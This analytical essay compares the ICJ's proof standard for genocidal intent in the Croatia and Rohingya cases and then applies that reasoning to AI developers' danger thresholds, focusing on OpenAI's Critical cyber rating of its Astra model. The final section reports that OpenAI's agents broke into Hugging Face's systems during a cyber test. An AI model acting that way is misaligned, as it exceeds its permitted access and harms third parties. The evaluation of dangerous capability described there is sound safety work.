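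The Court held that it is both necessary and "sufficient" for genocidal intent to be the only reasonable explanation left. Once that condition is met, judges cannot also demand a written order or a confession.

The test does not specify how likely another explanation must be to count as reasonable. A 25% chance that an army only wanted to drive a group out is clearly enough to defeat a claim of genocide, and a 1% chance probably isn't. The threshold lies somewhere between those figures, much as it does for reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

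The test also works awkwardly when an army has two aims, such as expelling most of a group and destroying those who remain. The Court accepts that expulsion can accompany genocide and may even be a sign of genocidal intent. But in practice it treated expulsion as a rival explanation, and both claims failed largely for that reason.

### Vukovar

Croatia relied especially on events in Vukovar, a city on the border with Serbia. The Yugoslav army and Serb forces besieged it from the end of August 1991 until it fell on 18 November. Croatia said the siege killed between 1,100 and 1,700 people, 70% of them civilians. Serbia objected that Croatia had not distinguished civilians from combatants, or unlawful killings from deaths in legitimate fighting.

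The ICJ held it proven that the attackers had killed Croat civilians, and did not need to settle the numbers to do so. It relied on some of Croatia's witness statements and on the ICTY's finding that the attack was partly a deliberate attack on civilians, who were by then mostly Croat.

After the surrender, on the night of 20 November, Serb forces at Ovčara killed another 194 people, whom they had taken from Vukovar's hospital and suspected of fighting for Croatia. Almost all were Croats, and most were sick or wounded. Serbia did not contest these killings and called them the gravest mass murder of Croats in the conflict. Croatia also alleged that 350 people died at the Velepromet camp. The ICTY had established that Serb forces killed at least 15 Croats there, and a survivor told the ICJ that he had seen a member of the Serb forces holding the head of a prisoner he had decapitated. The Court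 found that killings had occurred at Velepromet but could not say how many.

The judges next found that the acts formed a pattern. In one region after another, the attackers had shelled and occupied places where Croats lived, killed and abused people there, and then expelled the survivors. Serbia did not deny that some attacks had been systematic, but said they were meant to make the Croats leave.

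The remaining question was whether an intent to destroy the Croats was the only reasonable explanation. For the war as a whole, the Court agreed with the ICTY that the aim was to create an ethnically Serb territory by driving other people out. For Vukovar, the Court identified punishment as a further aim. The ICTY had found that the attackers were making an example of the city because Croatia had declared independence.

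The Court also considered what the attackers did with the Croats they captured. The attackers evacuated civilians they did not suspect of fighting, some to other parts of Croatia. They sent two groups of captured fighters to a prison in Serbia instead of killing them. The judges concluded that an intent to destroy the Croats was not the only reasonable explanation for what happened at Vukovar.

The treatment of the captives supports this conclusion better than the talk of punishment does. An army can punish a people by destroying part of it, so a motive to punish does not rule out an intent to destroy. It is harder to explain why an army that intended to destroy a people would spare so many of those it captured. Evacuation by itself proves little, since the army that committed genocide at Srebrenica also bused out the women and children. But that army killed the men it captured there, whereas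 the attackers at Vukovar spared many captured fighters.

The Court's reasoning about Ovčara is less satisfactory. It said that the perpetrators wanted to punish the prisoners as military enemies, not to destroy them as Croats, and supported this by quoting an ICTY finding about the beatings there. Men who beat prisoners out of hatred for enemy soldiers may well have killed them for the same reason, but the Court did not discuss the motive for the killings separately.

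Croatia had two more pieces of evidence from Vukovar. In a video made during the siege, the paramilitary leader known as Arkan told his men to fire rocket launchers at the upper floor because the Croats were there, and not to kill the Serbs, who he said were in the basements. The Court thought it difficult to infer anything from one isolated instance. A Yugoslav army security officer also reported in October 1991 that Arkan's troops were "committing uncontrolled genocide" around Vukovar. The Court normally gives extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker's own side, but this officer had given no examples or reasons for using the word "genocide".

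Finally, the Court found that Croatia's figure of 12,500 dead, even if correct, was small relative to the number of Croats in the regions concerned. The judges took this as a sign that the attackers had not used their opportunities to destroy the group. They also noted that the ICTY's prosecutor had never charged anyone with genocide against the Croats.

### The Brioni meeting

Unlike Croatia, Serbia had a nearly complete transcript of the other side's leaders planning the operation. On 31 July 1995 President Franjo Tudjman met his senior commanders on the island of Brioni and told them to strike so hard "that the Serbs will to all practical purposes disappear". Serbia presented this as proof that he meant to eliminate the Krajina Serbs.

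The Court read the rest of the sentence, in which Tudjman explained that any areas not taken at once must capitulate within a few days, and therefore took him to be describing a military objective. He had also said that civilians should have a way out, because the Serb army would follow them. In the Court's view, the transcript showed at most that Croatia's leaders expected most of the Serbs to flee and were happy for them to go.

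Serbia argued in the alternative that Croatia's conduct before, during and after the operation revealed genocidal intent. The Court applied the same test it had used for Croatia's claim. It found that the proven killings were not on a scale that could only point to genocide. Even if Croatia had stopped refugees from returning, as Serbia alleged, that would show a wish to remove a population, not to destroy it.

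Both claims therefore failed because the acts could be explained as expulsion. Forcing a population out can itself be a serious crime, but the Court had jurisdiction only over genocide. So a state accused under the Convention can defend itself by arguing that its forces intended a different crime, as Serbia openly did.

### The votes and the dissent

The Court rejected Croatia's claim by fifteen votes to two and Serbia's counter-claim unanimously. The two judges who dissented on Croatia's claim were Budislav Vukas, whom Croatia had appointed, and Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade of Brazil.

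Cançado Trindade wrote in his dissent that the Court "seems to have imposed too high a threshold" for genocidal intent. He thought this threshold was inconsistent with the settled case law of the international criminal tribunals.

This criticism is hard to accept if it is aimed at the wording, because the Court had just adopted a formula that the ICTY itself used. It has more force against the way the Court applied the formula. The Tolimir judges had spoken of all the evidence taken together, but the ICJ went through context, opportunity, Arkan's video and the officer's report in turn, and then dismissed Croatia's whole list of 17 factors in one sentence. The list also had weaknesses. *Separate opinion of Judge Keith* recalls Croatia's original argument that each factor was enough by itself to prove genocidal intent. Yet the list included the suppression of Croat culture and the looting of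 monuments, neither of which comes close to proving an intent to kill off a group.

### Six governments ask for a balanced reading

The same test was at issue in the case The Gambia brought against Myanmar on 11 November 2019. The Gambia accused Myanmar's army and security forces of trying to destroy the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It said they had murdered and raped Rohingya and burned their villages, often with people locked inside the houses, during "clearance operations" that began in October 2016 and expanded in August 2017. The Gambia was not itself a victim, but the Court had accepted that each party to the Genocide Convention owes its obligations to all the others.

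The Court's Statute also lets other parties to a treaty intervene in a case to say how they think the Court should interpret the treaty, but not to argue about the facts. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom intervened together on 15 November 2023, and the Maldives filed a separate declaration the same day (ICJ, 2024). Four more states had joined by the hearings in January 2026, bringing the total to eleven.

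In their *Joint Declaration of Intervention* (2023), the six governments quoted Cançado Trindade's complaint but did not ask the Court to abandon the 2015 test. They thought the test, "read properly", could allow for the special gravity of genocide without making it almost impossible to prove. They made three requests about inference.

They first wanted the judges to discard any explanation that the evidence does not reasonably support before asking whether genocidal intent is the only explanation left. This is close to what the Court had already said in 2015. The approach would stop a state from defeating a claim just by naming another possible motive.

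Their next request was more ambitious. They pointed out that the Court had framed the test for inferences from a pattern of conduct, and argued that it could not be the threshold when judges also had other grounds for inferring intent, such as the scope and severity of what the perpetrators did. But scope and severity are hard to separate from the pattern. In 2015 the Court counted the scale of the attacks and the nature of the injuries among the most important evidence of a pattern. If judges could consider that evidence separately, the test would apply to little else.

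The governments also asked the Court to consider the evidence as a whole. They cited an ICTY appeal judgment in which the Appeals Chamber warned that a "compartmentalized mode of analysis" obscured the question of whether the accused had genocidal intent.

Much of the declaration was about what the whole should include. The six governments argued that judges should not concentrate on the number of dead, and should also count as victims the people whom the perpetrators injured, raped or displaced. They relied on the Krstić appeal judgment, which held that a perpetrator need not have chosen the most efficient way of destroying a group. If accepted, their argument would weaken the comparison the Court made in 2015 between the number of Croats killed and the size of the group.

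The governments argued that sexual violence can damage a group's ability to have children, both physically and through the stigma attached to victims. They also said that it cannot advance any military objective and so can be compelling evidence of an intent to destroy. But this argument does not rule out an intent to expel, since the same declaration notes that sexual violence makes people flee. Rape on a large scale is therefore good evidence against a claim that soldiers were only fighting insurgents. It is weaker evidence that they intended to destroy a population rather than expel it, unless other circumstances point to destruction, for instance that the perpetrators mutilated women so that they could not have children.

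The governments' argument about children is similar. If soldiers kill many children, their government can hardly say they were only removing a security threat. Children are also essential to a group's survival, so targeting them suggests an intent to destroy at least part of it. The governments cited the Rwanda tribunal's judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu, which treated the killing of newborn babies as a sign that the killers wanted to wipe out the Tutsi entirely. Killing a baby is harder to explain as punishment of an enemy soldier than the murders at Ovčara were, but soldiers might still kill babies to terrify other families into leaving.

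The governments also wanted a lower threshold for "serious" harm when the victim is a child. They made a similar argument about conditions of life meant to destroy a group, since a food ration that an adult could survive on might kill a small child.

They treated forced displacement as possible evidence of genocidal intent, even if the displaced people did not end up in deadly conditions. The Court had said much the same in 2007 and 2015, but in the 2015 case, *Croatia v Serbia*, it used the displacement mainly as a reason to think the attackers had some other aim.

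Lastly, they asked the Court to recognise that UN reports, such as those from fact-finding missions, can have special value because their authors have no stake in the case. Such reports would matter most where no criminal tribunal has tried the perpetrators.

### Lowering the standard, or reading the evidence together

A judge who considers the evidence as a whole may find genocide where a judge who applies the same standard to each piece separately does not. Suppose a judge initially thinks an army is as likely to have wanted to destroy a group as to expel it. She then learns three facts about the army's conduct, each three times as likely if it wanted to destroy the group. Her estimate of the probability that the army wanted to destroy the group rises from 50% to 75% after the first fact, 90% after the second and about 96% after the third.

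If the standard is 95%, none of the three facts proves the intent alone, but together they do. A judge who tests each fact separately will therefore reject a claim that the combined evidence proves. Lowering the standard to 70% is a different change, because the first fact would then be enough and the judge could ignore the other two.

The calculation works only if the facts are independent, which reports from a single source are not, and if they fit one explanation better than the other. If an army trying to expel a population would be as likely to shell towns, kill prisoners and burn houses as one trying to destroy it, a judge who starts at 50% will still be at 50% after adding up any number of such facts. Considering all of Croatia's evidence together might have helped its case, but its main problem was that much of the evidence fitted expulsion about as well as destruction.

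An inspector could combine test results on an AI system in the same way. Three tests that each suggest a dangerous capability may together prove it to a strict standard, but not if they share a design flaw. The inspector's task would be easier in one respect, because a trigger finding does not require proof of intent. A breach finding might require it if the rule forbade only deliberate concealment.

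The requests in the joint declaration would change different things, and only one of them clearly risks lowering the standard of proof.

| Request | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Discard explanations the evidence does not support | Little, since the 2015 wording already implies it |
| Consider all the evidence together | How judges reach their degree of certainty |
| Use the test only for patterns of conduct | Possibly the standard itself, for other evidence of intent |
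| Accept lesser harm as serious when the victim is a child | What the accuser has to prove |
| Give special value to UN reports | How far judges trust one kind of source |

The third request is the risky one because the six governments did not say what standard should replace the test when it does not apply. If the judges still had to be fully convinced of intent, they would probably end up asking whether any other reasonable explanation remained. If they did not have to be fully convinced, the Court would be using a lower standard for the element that separates genocide from other crimes.

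## The Gambia v Myanmar (2026): the first finding that a state committed genocide

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. This was the first time it had held a state responsible for committing genocide. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court kept the "fully conclusive" standard of 2007 and the only-reasonable-inference test of 2015, under which Bosnia and Croatia had lost their main claims. The Gambia may have succeeded because it had better evidence. But the six dissenting judges thought the majority had weakened the threshold, and the Court also took a broader view than before of what it means to destroy a group.

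### The clearance operations and the votes

About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State before August 2017. On 25 August an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked at least 30 security outposts, and Myanmar launched its "clearance operations" the same day. The law firm Aceris Law reports in *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) that the Court accepted that the attacks had taken place and found credible evidence that ARSA had been violent towards civilians.

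The judges looked closely at what soldiers had done in three villages, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, and more briefly at several others. They then considered what the operations had in common. They thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 Rohingya dead, but they did not determine a total. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the operations wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

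Nobody disputed that the army's acts were legally attributable to Myanmar, the point on which Bosnia's claim about Srebrenica had failed. The Gambia therefore had one less thing to prove, which helps explain why this case produced the first finding that a state committed genocide.

*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, gives the votes on five of the claims.

| Claim against Myanmar | Result | Vote |
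|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | Responsible | 9–6 |
| Failing to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks | Breach | 9–6 |
| Failing to punish those responsible | Breach | 11–4 |
| Failing to pass the laws the Convention requires | Breach | 14–1 |
| Direct and public incitement to genocide | Not responsible | 14–1 |

At least two judges who did not find genocide must have found that Myanmar had failed in its duty to punish. Another law firm, Akin, explains in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) that a state must investigate once there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or a related act such as complicity. A judge can therefore be sure that Myanmar had such grounds and did too little about them without being sure that genocide took place. A treaty on AI could work the same way, requiring an inspection on reasonable suspicion but much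 stronger proof before anyone is condemned.

### The standard stays the same

In paragraph 80 of the judgment, the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and said that the certainty needed depends on the seriousness of the allegation. It also repeated its 2007 formula for the duties to prevent and punish. According to Courthouse News, Philippe Sands, one of The Gambia's lawyers, had used the Court's own wording to tell the judges that the remaining question was whether they were "fully convinced". The Court stated in paragraph 468 that it was fully convinced.

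Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited the Court to reconsider the "fully conclusive" standard, which she treated as specific to genocide. Marko Milanovic (2026), in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, notes that the Court reaffirmed it. Unlike Charlesworth, he thinks the standard would apply equally to crimes against humanity and war crimes, because the Court has never confined it to genocide.

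The wording of the 2007 judgment supports Milanovic, since it refers to charges of exceptional gravity in general. The Court's practice gives Charlesworth some support. In 2005 it upheld most of Congo's case against Uganda, which included the killing of civilians, without asking for fully conclusive evidence. An accuser who can call a massacre a crime against humanity rather than genocide does not have to prove an intent to destroy. If Charlesworth is right, and not Milanovic, the accuser would also face a lower standard of proof.

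Milanovic also thinks the Court avoided the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" in 2007 and 2015 only because people associate it with criminal trials, and that its own standard was in practice indistinguishable. Rosalyn Higgins had called the two standards comparable when she was the Court's president. The test for intent supports this view, because asking whether any other reasonable explanation remains is very close to asking whether there is any reasonable doubt. On this view, the nine judges in the majority were as sure that Myanmar's forces had genocidal intent as a criminal court must be to convict.

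### Establishing the facts without a criminal trial

In 2007 the Court took many of its facts about Srebrenica from trials at the ICTY, but it had no such trial findings about the Rohingya. Before the 2026 judgment, Adnan wrote in *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ* that this was the deeper difficulty in the case, because the judges had to decide how far they could trust bodies that were not courts.

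The most important of these was the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar. The Gambia compared the Mission's work to the UN Secretary-General's report on Srebrenica, to which the Court had given considerable authority in 2007. Myanmar replied that a report does not deserve weight merely because the UN produced it, and that the judges should assess its sources, method and quality, and the access its authors had. Myanmar's lawyers also called the Mission biased, as The Financial Express reported in *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*.

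The Court examined the Mission's method and treated its findings with some caution, because the Mission had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" something before reporting it. But the judges considered the method rigorous and, on the whole, thought the Mission even more credible than similar sources the Court had relied on in earlier cases.

A finding that meets a low standard of proof may still rest on strong evidence. The Mission may have had barely reasonable grounds for one finding and overwhelming evidence for another, and a judge cannot tell which is which from the standard alone. She has to look at how many people described the same event, whether they spoke independently, and whether other evidence confirms their accounts. A satellite image, for instance, can show that a village burned, but not who set fire to it or why.

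The Court gave considerable weight to the reports of a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. Milanovic says the Mechanism uses the stricter standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. He does not consider the Court's treatment of either body especially novel.

The judges accepted facts from outside sources but gave no weight to those sources' legal conclusions, so the Court had to decide for itself whether the army's offensive included "genocidal acts", as the Mission had concluded. This separation is sensible because a careful investigator may be right about what happened and still use a looser definition of genocide than the Court does. It also answers part of Myanmar's complaint, since the Court did not let the Mission decide the case.

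The Mechanism's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* lists only five people whom the judges heard in person: three witnesses and an expert called by The Gambia, and one witness called by Myanmar. Michael Becker of Trinity College Dublin says in the interview *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026) that most of the key evidence came from the reports of outside fact-finders. Few of the people behind those reports can have been cross-examined, whereas the ICTY's witnesses were. The Court therefore found the same standard of proof met on evidence that had been tested less rigorously. That is defensible if enough independent sources agree, but it makes the quality of the fact-finding unusually important.

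### Inferences from what Myanmar withheld

Myanmar denied investigators access, controlled much of the relevant information and failed to investigate properly itself. The Court therefore allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" about matters known only or mainly to Myanmar. The phrase closely follows *Corfu Channel*. Aceris Law stresses that the Court's approach did not reverse the burden of proof, so Myanmar never had to prove that it had not committed genocide.

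In 2007 the Court drew no conclusion from the redactions in the minutes of Yugoslavia's defence council, but Myanmar's conduct was worse. The Israeli news site Davar reported in *The International Court of Justice in The Hague* that, according to President Yuji Iwasawa, Myanmar had destroyed evidence by burning and disposing of bodies and by demolishing the places where the atrocities had happened. The Court also found that Myanmar had broken the Court's 2020 order to preserve evidence.

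An adverse inference can raise a judge's confidence above a strict threshold without lowering the threshold. A judge might be 80% sure that an army meant to destroy a group and think there is a 20% chance that it was only fighting insurgents. The army must have kept records of its targets. She would expect it to produce those records nine times out of ten if it was only fighting insurgents, and never if it meant to destroy the group. When it produces nothing, the chance that it was only fighting insurgents falls from 20% to about 2%.

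The result depends on how often an innocent state would also stay silent. If half of innocent states would, perhaps to protect military secrets, silence leaves that chance at 11%, and a judge who needs 95% certainty has to reject the claim. The same difficulty would arise if an AI developer refused to hand over its training records, because honest companies also guard trade secrets.

Liberal use of inference could in effect reverse the burden of proof. *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling 'Unfair'* (Outlook India) reports that the Court saw no evidence that the army had distinguished civilians from fighters. That alone would be a poor reason to rule against Myanmar, which did not have to supply such evidence. But The Gambia had also produced evidence of soldiers killing people whom nobody could have mistaken for fighters, which makes Myanmar's failure to show any attempt to spare civilians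 significant.

### The factors behind the finding of intent

The Court held that the 815,000 Rohingya of northern Rakhine were, by their number alone, a substantial part of Myanmar's Rohingya, so an attempt to destroy them could count as genocide. It then had to decide whether Myanmar's forces had meant to destroy them.

Akin reports that the judges refused to require a rigid or uniform pattern of conduct to infer intent. They considered the evidence together, as the governments that intervened in 2023 had wanted, but kept the test that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference. The Gambia thus had more freedom in how it built its case, though it still had to prove intent with as much certainty as before.

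The judgment groups the evidence of intent under four factors. How well each factor distinguishes an intent to destroy from an intent to expel is important because expulsion was the explanation that defeated Croatia's claim, but the Court did not rate the factors on this basis.

| Factor | Main evidence | Does it also fit a plan only to expel? |
|---|---|---|
| General context | Denial of citizenship, limits on marriage and births, hate speech by the army, earlier operations, forced displacement | Yes |
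| Selective targeting | Attacks on Rohingya villages, which other people then resettled | Yes |
| Acts against the foundations of the group | Mass sexual violence and attacks on children | Less well |
| System and scale | Thousands of killings, with common methods | Partly |

The context shows that Myanmar's army was hostile to the Rohingya. It had run a coordinated network on Facebook that portrayed them as a threat, and according to Davar, the Court said the army had described them as subhuman. This language makes an intent to destroy more plausible but cannot establish it, because an army that only wants to drive people out may well talk the same way.

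The evidence about the land is also ambiguous. The Court found that Myanmar had destroyed Rohingya villages and farmland in an organised way, built security bases and other permanent structures there, and promoted resettlement by other ethnic groups. Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* argues that not even a policy of expulsion would explain this, but a government that expels people and wants them never to return has good reason to build on their land. The resettlement is strong evidence against counter-insurgency, which does not require a new population, but weak evidence against expulsion.

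The violence against people is harder to explain as an attempt to expel them. According to Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*, the judges gave particular weight to widespread sexual violence, extreme violence against children, and attacks on people as they tried to escape. They cited estimates that up to 2,109 children under five had died. They also concluded that the sexual violence was meant to damage the Rohingya's will and ability to have children. That conclusion bears directly on whether the group could survive, so it goes further than a finding that soldiers used rape to terrify people into leaving.

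### Counter-insurgency, punishment and expulsion

Myanmar's main defence was that its army had been fighting ARSA. The insurgency was real and explains why soldiers entered the area, but not what they did to the people who lived there. Iwasawa listed the execution of men and boys in some places, the sexual violence, the targeting of babies, the burning of villages and the attacks on people fleeing. He said these acts were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations" (quoted in WGCU, *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya*, 2026).

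This is the most convincing part of the Court's reasoning. Milanovic points out that most of the victims were already in the soldiers' power when the soldiers killed or injured them. The Court did not have to ask whether a shell had been aimed at a military target, as it had when it considered Croatia's attack on the Krajina. The same question will be much harder in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, because most of the deaths in Gaza occurred during fighting.

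The Court next considered whether the army had wanted to punish the Rohingya collectively for ARSA's attacks. It answered that the violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". This is less persuasive, because collective punishment has no natural upper limit, and an army that blames a whole people for an attack may kill far more of them than it needs to. The kind of violence is better evidence than the amount, and the Court referred to both. Revenge more easily explains why a soldier would burn a suspected insurgent's house than why soldiers in many villages would attack young children and damage women's ability to give birth.

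The remaining explanation was expulsion. Expulsion clearly happened, since most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine fled within a short time. But the Court found that security forces "systematically shot at Rohingya as they were fleeing", and soldiers who want people to leave have little reason to kill those already leaving. They might do so to hurry the others or to frighten them out of ever returning, so the shootings alone do not rule out expulsion as the aim. They are stronger evidence against it when combined with the violence against children and women.

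In 2015 the Court had in practice treated expulsion as a rival explanation to genocidal intent. In 2026 the majority treated the manner of the expulsion as evidence of an intent to destroy, and said explicitly that genocidal intent can coexist with other aims. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference, but not the only intent.

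A judge might think it 80% likely that the army wanted both to expel the Rohingya and to destroy them, 16% likely that it wanted only to destroy them, and 4% likely that it wanted only to expel them. She is then 84% sure that it wanted to expel them and 96% sure that it wanted to destroy them. Only the 4% chance that it wanted expulsion alone counts against The Gambia. If she instead puts that chance at 20%, the claim fails.

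The same reasoning applies to ordinary crimes. A man who burns down his shop for the insurance money still intends to burn it down, so his motive casts no doubt on his intent. *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel’s Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026) quotes the criminologist Mark Kersten as saying that having several motives does not rule out genocidal intent.

Klamberg writes that the judges agreed on this distinction but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He thinks courts need a method for testing other explanations, in which they ask whether the evidence supports an explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Expulsion easily passes the first test, but passing the second depends on whether a plan for expulsion alone could reasonably account for the shootings on the road and the killing of small children. A judgment would be easier to check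 if the court answered both questions for every alternative instead of just calling an alternative unreasonable.

### The six dissenters

The six judges in the minority wrote a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment could each reasonably explain them. Xue Hanqin of China was almost certainly one of the six, since Outlook India reports that China's judge voted for Myanmar on all but one count.

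According to Akin, the dissenters also accused the majority of weakening the established threshold by relying on the combined weight of contextual material. They have a point about some of that material. Discriminatory laws, hate speech and the resettlement of villages fit expulsion about as well as destruction, so even together they should not make a judge much surer that the army wanted destruction. The objection is weaker for the attacks on children and on people who were fleeing, because the dissenters have to explain those attacks as terror or revenge, which is possible but less natural.

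Even so, the close vote makes it fair to ask how there could be only one reasonable inference if six experienced judges, having studied the whole record, considered another explanation reasonable. Myanmar's spokeswoman made a cruder version of this point the day after the judgment, when she said the decision was "not fair" because not all 15 judges had agreed with it.

The Court's rules do not require unanimity. Each judge has to decide for herself whether a reasonable alternative remains, even when colleagues she respects disagree. If a single dissent could show reasonable doubt, one judge could block any finding of genocide. But two changed votes would have reversed the result in The Gambia's case, whereas the Court had rejected Bosnia's main claim by thirteen votes to two. A strict standard is less reassuring when a bare majority can decide that the evidence meets it. A body that rules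 on dangerous AI systems would also have to decide how large a majority to require, because requiring two thirds would make a finding harder to reach even if the written standard stayed the same.

### What The Gambia failed to prove

The Court found that Myanmar's forces had committed three of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia alleged. They had killed members of the group, seriously harmed others, and imposed measures intended to prevent births. The fourth alleged act was deliberately inflicting conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, for which The Gambia cited restrictions on movement, food and medical care. The judges were not satisfied that these conditions could, over time, have killed a substantial part of the group.

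This rejection shows that the majority did not accept every allegation once it had decided that Myanmar was guilty, but it is only modest evidence of a strict standard of proof. Aceris Law notes that this kind of act has distinctive requirements, whereas a claim of killing members of a group has no minimum number of victims. The Gambia may have failed because the legal definition was more demanding, not because the judges required more certainty.

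The incitement claim is a better test. The Court found that some of the army's Facebook posts were meant to encourage violence against the Rohingya as a group. But it did not find that their writers had the specific intent to destroy the group, or that readers had understood the posts as a call to do so. It was therefore not convinced that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

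At least eight of the nine judges who found genocide must have joined this conclusion. They had just held, partly on the basis of the army's hate speech, that the army intended to destroy much of the Rohingya population. They did not assume that the posts were written with that intent, which suggests that they required separate proof of each charge. The posts could support an inference about the whole campaign without proving what the people who wrote them wanted at the time.

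### Did the standard change?

Mark Kersten said of the test for inferring intent that "the standard did not change", and the text of the judgment supports him. The dissenters complain that the majority diluted the test in applying it. Their complaint is hard to settle because the Court has never said how unlikely another explanation has to be before it stops being reasonable. Nine judges may have required less certainty than their predecessors did, or they may have been just as demanding and found the evidence stronger, and the wording of the test is consistent with both possibilities.

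A third possibility is that the Court changed what an accuser has to prove. In *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"*, published before the judgment, Deen-Racsmány (2026) explained that the Court had until then understood "destroy" to mean physical or biological destruction. Both sides had accepted this definition in their oral arguments, but she urged the judges to reconsider it.

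Aceris Law reports that the Court no longer limited the destruction of a group to the death, biological destruction or physical injury of its members. It gave serious mental harm and the transfer of children as examples of acts that can end a group's existence while its members stay alive. The Court still tied destruction to the acts listed in the Convention, so destroying a people's cultural heritage is still not genocide by itself.

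A broader meaning of destruction makes intent easier to prove at any standard of proof. A judge may be only 60% sure that an army wanted to kill off a people, but 96% sure that it wanted either to do that or to damage them so badly that they could not continue as a group. The drafters of an AI treaty could similarly make a dangerous capability easier to prove by defining it more widely, and readers could not detect this from the treaty's standard of proof alone.

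Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, criticise the Court's new approach for making it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They doubt that blurring these categories will necessarily strengthen the protection that the Convention offers. Their concern is reasonable, because an army that drives people out with enough cruelty may also leave them unable to live as a group, and then expulsion is no longer a clear alternative to destruction. States also have an incentive to describe other crimes as genocide, because the Convention gives the Court jurisdiction only over genocide. The judgment does keep some limits. The Court held that forced displacement alone does not amount to the act of causing serious harm, let alone prove genocidal intent.

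Comparing the case with Croatia's claim helps to separate these explanations. In 2015 the Court treated the small proportion of Croats killed as a weakness in Croatia's claim. The 10,000 Rohingya dead were about 1.2% of those living in northern Rakhine. By the same reasoning, that proportion would have been a serious problem for The Gambia.

Croatia would probably still have lost under the 2026 approach, because Serb forces had evacuated civilians and spared many of the fighters they captured at Vukovar. It is less certain that the 2015 judges would have ruled for The Gambia. This suggests that the judgments differ mainly because the court in 2026 interpreted destruction more broadly and drew inferences more freely against a state that hides evidence. There is less evidence that it accepted a lower degree of certainty.

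## How AI developers decide that a danger threshold has been reached

The companies that build the most capable AI systems already decide for themselves when a system has become dangerous enough to need special precautions, and they sometimes pause work on it. These decisions are the closest existing practice to a trigger finding, the formal finding that the condition for a halt exists. A company can make such a decision overnight, without accusing anyone, on evidence that the International Court of Justice might well consider only suggestive.

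### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its procedure in *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. It sets two thresholds for each, High and then Critical. The harms at issue would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it is supposed to halt further development until it has, though it can end that halt by itself.

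A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems (those with extra protection against attack). It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not state a standard of proof. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for automated tests in advance, but the decision itself is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This resembles the French judge's standard of inner conviction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found a similar gap in the passages on safeguards, which generally give no level of assurance, and argues that this makes the framework a weak commitment. Rosalyn Higgins made much the same complaint about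 the ICJ's judgment in *Oil Platforms*.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The announcement gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

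Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold. It said it had also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run. It took these wider measures partly because of the doubt about Astra, but also because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test.

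OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), this time with published evidence. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

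OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which came from long experiments on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a widely used browser. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra gained privileged access to a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

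The security company Irregular also tested Astra. OpenAI reports that the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results leave little doubt that Astra could break into at least one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI's summary of its finding follows the first definition of Critical, which requires "many" such systems. Inferring "many" from two takes some judgement, and Irregular's results are slight evidence against that inference. A court that required fully conclusive evidence might have accepted that Astra broke into both systems but not that it had reached the Critical threshold.

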